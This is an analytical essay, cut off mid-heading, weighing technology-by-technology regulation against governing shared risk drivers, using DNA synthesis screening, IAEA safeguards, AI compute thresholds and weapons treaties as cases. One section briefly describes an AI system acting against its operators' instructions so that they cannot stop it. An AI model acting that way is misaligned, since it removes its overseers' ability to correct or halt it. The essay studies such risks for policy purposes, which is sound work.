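# Governing Technologies One at a Time or Governing the Risks They Share

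## The choice and the terms used to describe it

Technology governance is the laws, public institutions and expertise a society uses to try to limit the harm that technologies do without losing their benefits. Governments often build it around one technology at a time, with a nuclear regulator, a set of rules for synthetic biology, or a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Yet technologies that have little else in common share some causes of danger: companies and states race each other, governments fail to coordinate, and infrastructure that everyone depends on breaks easily. The choice is whether to organize rules, institutions and expertise around individual technologies or around the causes of danger they share.

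The choice matters even for a single commercial order. A company might use an AI model to design a DNA sequence, then order the physical molecule from a supplier in another country. Many such suppliers screen their orders by comparing each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. The order involves an AI developer, a biotechnology company, a foreign manufacturer and a customs post, which usually answer to different authorities.

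### Rule, mandate and expertise

Arguments about the choice tend to conflate three decisions: what a rule applies to, what a body's mandate covers, and what the body's staff know.

A rule's regulatory target is what the rule attaches to, which can be a technology, a use, a company, an outcome or a condition of the wider system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare models, uses and companies as targets for rules on the most capable AI systems, and prefer companies. Their rule would apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research, for example, passed a set level. They argue against rules on models by citing California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That autumn, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding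 and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also separate what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. A law may apply to a company because of its size, yet impose some duties that concern its models.

A rule that targets a technology needs a definition of technology. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard) defines it as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability, but excludes law and other regulatory systems. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) considers whether such a broad category is useful, given that the birth control pill and nuclear power raise very different legal questions. She keeps it because dissimilar technologies unsettle the law in similar ways. Railways and in vitro fertilisation both created a demand for new rules, made it unclear how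 old rules applied, brought some rules to bear on cases their drafters had not considered, and removed the reasons for others.

A body's mandate is the field over which it has authority, and it need not match the target of the rules the body administers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA and RNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The policy's target is narrow, since it covers one family of products bought by one group of customers. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for writing the screening standards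 and testing the screening tools, has a remit that covers measurement and standards across American industry. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* sets out the programme under which a specialist team there works on this one problem. A government can therefore combine a narrow rule, a broad institution and specialist staff.

An agency with a broad mandate can also lack staff with the knowledge to carry it out. A specialist works mainly on one field or technology, while a generalist works across many policy fields. US border agents have authority over nearly everything that enters the country and can seize suspect biological material, but according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, they lack standard protocols for identifying it. More legal power would not help them identify unlabelled samples. The legal scholar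 Cary Coglianese argues that regulators of new technology need, above all, people with the background and skills to understand the technology and its problems.

### Shared drivers and systemic risk

A shared driver is a cause that raises danger across several technologies, such as competitive racing, secrecy or weak international coordination. The DNA order involves at least two of these. Gammack, who works in the industry, observes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a supplier to turn a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. He has a commercial interest in rules that bind his rivals, but NTI notes that the White House policy's preamble describes the same pressure on responsible firms. Weak coordination adds to this pressure. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate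 on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34% and warns that customers could take their orders to more permissive countries if the United States alone required screening.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connected parts and damages the whole. One large bank's collapse, for example, can bring down others that have lent to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, after the 2008 crisis, international regulators sorted the most important banks into five classes and set stricter capital requirements for the higher ones. They keep the top class empty to deter any bank from growing into it. A comparable risk would arise in DNA synthesis if most suppliers relied on the same screening software and it had a flaw. The EU AI Act uses the term in its own sense, applying it to a class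 of very advanced models called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* likens these to the "dual-use foundation models" of an American executive order.

Risk analysts also break a danger into hazard (the direct threat), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the people or things in its path). In the DNA order, the hazard would be a dangerous sequence in physical form. The vulnerabilities include a supplier that ships without checking and a hospital system unprepared for an outbreak. The exposure is the population that an outbreak could reach. Different institutions can act on each. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). She wants more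 money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

### Losing control of a machine and losing control of events

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a technology or the system around it. The phrase covers two different situations. In the first, operators lose control of a machine, as when an AI system acts against their instructions and they cannot stop it. In the second, every machine does what its operator wants, but society can no longer steer where the technology leads. Most writing on AI uses the phrase for the first situation, though Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has applied it to military technologies in general.

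Chin and colleagues complain that the AI literature discusses loss of control at length but rarely defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway, and an honest lottery player does not control the draw, because they cannot win reliably. The definition does not mention commanding a machine, so a shepherd who works through a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep.

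Control in this sense comes in degrees. A person, an organisation or humanity as a whole may have it, and may lose it over some minor goal while keeping it over the goals that matter more. A claim that control has gone therefore needs to specify who has lost it and at what level. Chin and colleagues set four conditions for having it:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
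- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the whole and the goals of its parts.

Their example of a working loop at the scale of humanity is the response to ozone loss. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

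The DNA order can break that loop even though the AI model designs what the company asks for and the supplier makes what the company orders. If the supplier does not screen orders, neither government learns that this one exists. If customs officers open the parcel and cannot identify the contents, they have nothing to act on. If the supplier's own country has no rule on the matter, its officials may know all about the order and still have no power to intervene. A more obedient AI model would not fix any of these problems. If the model had ignored its instructions, the fault would lie with its developer, and a regulator of AI models would be the natural body to handle it.

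This definition is so broad that a government cannot tell from the term alone which cases are emergencies. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control as they define it has existed for a long time, and their cases range from a company that replaced customer-service staff with AI and then had to hire again, to autonomous weapons. Stix and colleagues, whom they cite, propose grading cases by severity and persistence, which would partly solve this problem. Another objection comes from social theory. Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a political or economic system from outside, and that outsiders can only disturb it and watch how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who can observe a system and shape its conditions so that it reliably moves towards a goal already has control, if imperfectly. The case for governing shared drivers depends heavily on this reply,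 because a government can shape conditions such as racing and secrecy but can hardly abolish them by order.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing also affects how well a society can control a technology. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that control requires knowledge of a technology's harmful effects and the power to change it, and that societies seldom have both at once. Evgeny Morozov quotes him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Early on, the technology is still taking shape, but its effects are unknown. By the time they are clear, businesses, workers and users have come to depend on the technology and resist change.

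DNA synthesis is at both stages at once. Some laboratories already own benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on site. According to 王's report, Gronvall worries that the November policy covers only newly made machines and that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. AI-designed sequences are still at the early stage. They may look less and less like anything in nature, which Gammack expects could make screening against lists of known pathogens less reliable. Officials must write standards for these sequences before anyone has much experience of the problem.

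History contradicts the strongest form of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds the tension real but often manageable. A new product often causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, so regulators can foresee the harm before they understand the product. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example, yet its operators and regulators, like those in civil aviation, built precaution into equipment, procedures and training. The safety record has been far better than critics in the 1970s expected. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or where the technology is diffuse and ill defined.

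That record does not settle the choice. The familiar routes to harm are a reason to prefer institutions that follow causes from one product to the next, but nuclear power and aviation are a reason to prefer institutions that know one kind of system thoroughly. Racing between companies or states is one of the harder cases because the risk arises from how people respond to an innovation.

### Who would answer for the DNA order

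If the buyer is a private American company with no federal research money, the November 2026 policy does not apply to its purchase. Which body is responsible then depends on the arrangement a government adopts instead.

Where each technology has its own regulator, one body is responsible for the DNA order and another for the AI model. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would move the United States in this direction by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The bill would also call for a review of gaps among existing federal biosecurity authorities, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The foreign supplier would answer to its own country's regulator, if there is one.

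A body responsible for shared drivers would address the competition that rewards suppliers for skipping checks and the lack of common rules between the two countries, and it would look for the same pressures among AI developers. Its tools could include diplomacy and trade. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions on market access may spread screening abroad through economic incentives. The body would not handle the order itself, so someone else would still have to inspect the parcel.

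Under an integrated regime, one body or treaty covers all emerging technologies. A single authority would be responsible for the model, the order and the shipment, and a treaty could extend its jurisdiction to the supplier. The authority would have to understand AI and biology well enough to judge each.

The last arrangement needs no new body. Police, prosecutors, courts and customs would deal with the order under technology-neutral rules, which apply to conduct or harm whatever technology a person uses. For example, Bennett Moses notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. A court can punish the buyer for what he does with the DNA, but it may struggle to enforce the rules against a supplier abroad.

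Supporters of technology-specific governance, meaning rules or bodies that cover one technology, argue that dangers and remedies depend on technical detail. Others would build institutions around the drivers of risk that technologies share, because they expect the causes of danger in the last technology to produce danger in the next. A third group wants an integrated regime because they think emerging technologies now interact too closely for separate bodies to manage. Defenders of general law and rules about uses would rely on what the law already forbids. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the firmest version of their case, arguing that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves.

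## The case for governing each technology separately

Supporters of technology-specific governance point out that different technologies cause disasters in different ways. A nuclear explosion takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, while an epidemic can start from a sample too small to see. An AI system that acts against its operators is software, which anyone with the files can copy. An inspector trained to weigh plutonium has no particular skill at reading a genome or testing a model. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings in 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that governments have repeatedly formed bodies around single technologies because understanding a technology takes a dedicated staff and because central coordination of its oversight can be more efficient. His examples include the American agencies for radio, railways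 and aviation.

### The premises

The position depends on four claims, some more secure than others.

Dangers arise through different mechanisms, so the knowledge that prevents one is of limited use against another. Asteroids, though not a technology, illustrate this. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) mapped the international arrangements for eight kinds of global hazard. It found that a small community of astronomers and space agencies handles asteroid detection, tracking and deflection research reasonably well. Much less exists for the aftermath of an impact, which would fall mostly to general disaster bodies. A large asteroid would cool the climate and damage critical infrastructure, much as a super-volcano or a nuclear war would. Differences in mechanism are therefore a good argument for specialised prevention but a weaker one for specialised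 recovery.

Each technology also has its own point at which control is practical. The case for separate governance depends mostly on this claim, because a rule applied at the wrong point burdens everyone it covers without preventing harm.

A rule needs a scope that inspectors and courts can apply. An inspector can check a limit on uranium containing 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235, but has nothing to measure under an instruction to prevent reckless competition. Setting such a limit takes technical knowledge. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaced a human operator in any way. Calo's Brookings paper recounts that critics pointed out this covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and that the state had to repeal and replace the definition. AI as a whole is even harder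 to define. Rhodes and Kemp note an open debate over whether AI can be regulated as a class, since it is a set of techniques and not one technology. They think its catastrophic uses, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, form a cluster distinct enough to govern.

Finally, a body set up to govern one technology has a clear task, and the public knows whom to blame if it fails. But the body can also use that task as an excuse to avoid other problems the technology raises. When Americans began to worry about surveillance by drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that its expertise was in safety, not civil liberties. According to Calo, it formally addressed privacy only after heavy outside pressure.

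### What makes a control point

A control point is a stage in the making or use of a technology where an authority can see what is happening and stop it. Anyone who wants to do serious harm must pass through a good control point, or can avoid it only with great difficulty or expense. Officials can detect and measure what passes through it, the suppliers or sites are few enough to watch, and legitimate users face only tolerable delays.

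Nuclear weapons come closest to having all of these. Uranium ore is common, but natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and a state needs an enrichment plant to raise that share. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A government can hide a bomb design on a computer, but it still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build the bomb.

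### Counting plutonium and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for the peaceful purposes they have promised. In 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, for 190 states. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This amount allows for losses in processing and is not the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming the workshops exist and the other components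 are ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The amounts determine how much inspectors must be able to notice, and the times help determine how often they must look.

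The checking itself is a form of bookkeeping. A plant's operator records the opening stock, adds what arrives or is produced, and subtracts what leaves. The result is the stock the plant ought to hold. The operator then measures what is really there, and inspectors verify both the records and the measurements. The difference has its own name:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

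At most reactors, the nuclear material sits in sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify. Material is harder to account for at plants that handle it as powder, liquid or gas, because every measurement has some error and some material clings to pipes and filters. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

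A state might take that amount all at once or in small portions over many months, so the inspectors have a goal for each. They also have to expect deception, such as the glossary's examples of false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during the inspection. They use seals, cameras and laboratory samples to detect it.

Iran shows the method in use and its limits. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking the country's nuclear facilities, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it was enough material for as many as ten bombs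 but stressed that Iran did not have such a weapon, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports. Iran also held about 6,024 kg enriched to no more than 5%. That stock weighed nearly fourteen times as much but came to only about four significant quantities, and would have taken far longer to turn into weapon parts.

The highly enriched stock was uranium hexafluoride, which by the glossary's estimates would take one to three weeks to turn into weapon parts. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of such material within a month. By 30 July 2025 it was telling Iran that verification was overdue. On 13 November 2026 it still could not say where the stock was or conclude that none had been diverted, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September its governing board had referred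 Iran to the UN Security Council, the first referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The episode supports the claim about clear tasks, because the agency has a definite question to answer and, when it can't, reports in kilograms how much material it is unable to verify. But accounting cannot reopen a site that a government has closed during a war. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. More precise measurement would do little to settle a dispute like this, which is about rivalry and trust.

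The thresholds are also open to challenge. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, while the agency uses 8. Halving the agency's figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, at great expense to the agency, which is chronically short of money, so the number has become a political matter among member states. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an older proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the one for plutonium to roughly 1 kg. If the critics are right, a state could take enough material for a weapon even while the agency met all its official targets. Still, both sides can test the number against physics and engineering, which is possible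 in few other areas of technology policy.

### DNA orders and computing chips

Safeguards that track material by weight would be useless against a pathogen, because a living organism multiplies. Screening of DNA orders therefore relies on information, and it works only while laboratories get their DNA from suppliers who screen orders. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, noted that individuals could already order custom strands online for several thousand dollars, or buy a machine and print their own. When a laboratory owns a synthesizer, the check has to be built into the device or into its sale.

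For AI, the most discussed control point is the computing power used to train models, which resembles fissile material in some ways. The supply of the most advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in 2022. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

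Regulators can also count computing power, and both California's failed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act used it to set a threshold. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, reaching the Californian bill's 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. That is equivalent to 30,000 chips running for a little over three months, and a regulator can look for an installation of that size.

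A threshold for computing power means something different from a threshold for plutonium. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, even if experts disagree about what it is. No comparable minimum is known for the computing power behind a dangerous ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more from less, as OpenAI did with o1-mini. Film studios and weather forecasters also use the same chips. Unlike plutonium, a finished model is a file that can be copied, and once somebody has a copy, controls on training come too late.

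These differences are good evidence that control points are specific to each technology. A single inspectorate could employ people for all three technologies, but it would have to run three separate methods. The differences also show that having a control point is a matter of luck. Nuclear technology has an excellent one, AI has one that may be weakening, and synthetic biology has one that is spreading from a limited number of suppliers to many laboratory benches. The case for governing each technology separately is strongest where the technology's physical properties make it easier to control.

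### Two treaties that ban by purpose

Chemical and biological weapons allow something close to a controlled comparison. Diplomats first dealt with them together, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits their use in war, but each now has its own treaty. Both treaties use a general purpose criterion, which prohibits any non-peaceful use of chemistry or biology, rather than a list of banned technologies. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as soon as a chemist invents it. Rhodes and Kemp report that member states have repeatedly confirmed that the criterion covers new scientific advances.

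Defining a ban by purpose works well, but it makes inspection difficult because no instrument can detect purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention solves this by adding lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, which states must declare and inspectors can check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in the early 2000s after the United States withdrew its support, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

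The chemical weapons treaty has far more resources than the biological weapons treaty. According to a 2019 mapping by Rhodes and Kemp, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year, while the biological treaty had a support unit of three people. Its members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The OPCW also has a scientific board that follows developments in chemistry, while the biological treaty depends heavily on academies and research institutes that do such work without official standing.

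The Soviet Union showed what a ban without verification can permit. It was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, which hold its official texts, yet after signing it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Baum and Wilson mention one project to engineer a highly virulent anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site, and its formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

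Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Inspection did not make Syria comply, but within a few years it produced a finding that other governments could act on.

Staff and budgets explain only part of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties. A chemical arsenal requires tons of material and an industrial plant to produce it, while a biological weapon can be grown from a tiny culture in equipment that also makes vaccines. The biological treaty also permits work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Inspectors might well have detected the vast Soviet programme, but they might miss a small one today. The biological treaty may therefore lack inspectors partly because biology lacks a good control point, and 500 staff would not automatically create one. Still,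 the comparison is evidence against a simple version of the technology-specific case, which holds that giving each technology its own treaty is enough, because the biological ban has been in force since 1975 and has had almost nobody to apply it for most of that time.

### Proposals for new bodies

Calo's proposal began with reports from Toyota customers that their vehicles had accelerated by themselves, sometimes fatally. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that floor mats could trap the pedals, but some experts suspected the software, and the agency had nobody who could settle the question. It turned to NASA, whose engineers build software for spacecraft, and in February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause. Calo took this as proof that the government had the necessary expertise, but that car safety regulation shouldn't depend on borrowing it from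 the space programme.

Calo's Brookings paper found the same lack of expertise elsewhere. The FAA did not know how to answer Amazon about delivery drones, so it said no. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequencies. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved robotic surgery too fast by treating it as a version of keyhole surgery. Calo wanted a small Federal Robotics Commission of engineers working beside lawyers and policy experts. It would fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and submit briefs to courts. It would not write or enforce rules, at least at first, because he thought general enforcement would be harmful so early in the technology's development.

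Calo answered two criticisms that apply to most such proposals. The first was that existing bodies, such as NIST or the White House science office, could hold the expertise. Calo agreed that they could in theory, but expected that spreading the knowledge among them would make less sense as robotics grew. The second came from the writer Cory Doctorow, who objected that any legal principle that fit robots would also fit computers. Calo replied that robots act physically on the world and that the law already treats physical harm differently. A customer whose word processor destroys an important document generally can't sue the maker, but one whose robot breaks a bone often can. This is a reasonable defence of robotics as a legal category, but a weaker defence of Calo's own list, which included stock-trading algorithms that do not act physically on anyone.

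Congress never set up the commission, although the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 do some of the advisory work he described.

A more recent proposal has been better received. Through the defence act for 2022, Congress established the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as an independent body within the legislative branch (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2025). Its members include two senators and two representatives. In its April 2025 report, NSCEB complained that American biotechnology policy was piecemeal, with research and regulation scattered across departments. It said that earlier attempts at coordination had failed to keep up with the science, and that none had put a senior official in charge.

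The commission proposes a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The president would appoint its director, who would also hold a post in the White House budget office and so have a say over what departments spend. The office would write a national strategy, assess threats to national security, help simplify regulation and report to Congress each year. The director would be accountable overall, but departments would keep their experts and the daily work, and each would have a senior official responsible for biotechnology.

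Congress has taken up many of the commission's other ideas but has not approved the central office. According to NSCEB, 21 provisions have become law and the White House has acted on nine recommendations. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reports that the Senate's defence bill in July 2025 contained a narrower version, a Biotechnology Management Office to coordinate work within the Pentagon. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists the full version, which Representative Stephanie Bice, a member of the commission, offered as amendment 466 to the defence bill for 2027. The text she submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) dates from June 2026, and NSCEB's newsletter still described the office as a proposal later that summer.

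Both designs would have one body promote a technology while helping to oversee it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, in large part because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. The biotechnology office would be badly placed to slow development, since the main argument for it is that the United States must stay ahead of China. This is a flaw in these designs more than in technology-specific governance, because Congress can separate the two jobs, as it did for nuclear power. But the groups that lobby for a single-technology body usually want the technology to succeed.

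### Dangers that fall between regimes

Critics of separate regimes point to the gaps between them. Baum and Wilson show how three treaties leave such gaps in the rules for engineered organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity directs states to manage the risks of modified organisms but prescribes no particular steps, such as secure laboratories or safety training. The Cartagena Protocol requires risk assessments, but only for harm to biological diversity, and it concentrates on trade. The Biological Weapons Convention concerns hostile use, so an accident in a peaceful laboratory is largely outside it. A dangerous virus created for a legitimate reason could therefore escape through a faulty pipe in a laboratory for which no treaty had set a safety standard.

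A defender can reply that this is a gap within one technology, and that a better treaty on bioengineering would close it. Baum and Wilson list such a treaty among their options, although they suggest that a framework covering several emerging technologies might be ideal. Separate regimes can also be designed to overlap. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, so a state can't escape one treaty by claiming that a toxin belongs under the other. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and it left the separate treaties in place.

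The reply is less convincing where two technologies combine. If an AI model helps someone design a pathogen, that person still has to obtain the physical DNA, so a biological regulator can intervene at that point. But the AI developer's staff can see the conversation with the model, while the people who can recognise the danger may work for the biological regulator, so somebody has to connect them. A duty to share information might be enough, and Calo's proposed commission, which was to advise regulators in other fields, is a possible model for how specialists could do this. Such arrangements have to be set up deliberately. At the international level, Rhodes and Kemp found fragmented mandates and no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks.

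### Technologies nobody foresaw

A government cannot set up a regulator for a technology that does not exist yet, but supporters of separate regimes usually answer that existing regimes can be extended to cover new technologies. The general purpose criterion allows this within chemistry and biology. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows it through added protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. But adding a protocol takes political will. When campaigners asked for one on autonomous weapons, the great powers showed little interest, and Rhodes and Kemp thought the effort unlikely to succeed.

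Stretching existing rules can also go wrong when officials mistake a new technology for a variant of an old one, as happened with robotic surgery. Spotting a new technology early requires someone who watches more than one field. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology seems to agree, although its own remit is a single technology. It recommends an office to compare American and foreign progress across critical technologies, including AI and quantum computing, with a shared library of forecasting work, because each agency now builds this capacity from scratch. The objection succeeds on this point, but it justifies shared forecasting and not necessarily a shared regulator.

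### Regimes that start too late

Specialised regimes tend to follow the disaster or boom that creates demand for them. The first nuclear weapons exploded in 1945, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force in 1970, by which time five countries had the bomb. Even then, inspectors mainly checked what states chose to declare. The agency began to reform this system only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Those reforms led in 1997 to a model agreement with wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

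Rules for a specific technology can be useful even if they arrive late. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of that, so safeguards are only part of the reason. Once established, a specialised body can also anticipate developments in its field. According to NSCEB, the FDA regularly brings in experts on emerging medical devices and prepares its reviewers before the products arrive.

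Nuclear technology, however, left governments time to regulate it. Enrichment plants take years to build, so governments could set up a regime decades late, while most of them still had no weapon. Once a pathogen has escaped or thousands of people have copied a model, there is much less left to regulate. Calo proposed hiring people before writing rules, since a few dozen engineers cost little even if the technology disappoints, and can save years if it succeeds. But this works only if a legislature acts early, and Congress has still not created the commission he proposed twelve years ago.

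## The case for governing the causes that dangerous technologies share

A government that regulates technologies one at a time has to start again whenever a new one appears. It could instead act on the conditions that make many technologies dangerous, which would partly prepare it for inventions nobody has thought of yet. People who favour this approach disagree about which conditions matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to weak policing and weak cooperation between states. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, points to the complexity of the systems that rival armed forces build. Scholars of disasters worry more about how fragile modern societies are. Others worry about competitive races, or about institutions that no longer need people.

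### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invented it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

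Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. In that world, the American government might have banned nuclear physics, but researchers who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Police could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries, so extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

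The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order, which has three features:

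- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

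Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet |
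| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can devastate civilisation | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating capability | Nuclear weapons in a world where whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's arsenal |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

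Which type a disaster belongs to depends on why people acted. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but also feared that Germany might get the bomb first. If they had gone ahead because of that rivalry, any resulting disaster would belong at least partly to type 2a.

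Nuclear technology can illustrate three of the four types, and each calls for a different remedy. The incentive to strike first could also arise with biological weapons, swarms of armed drones or AI. The typology's best argument for organising governance around causes is that a regulator of nuclear technology faces several unrelated problems, while a body that could settle disputes between rival states would help with one problem across several technologies.

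### From narrow controls to general ones

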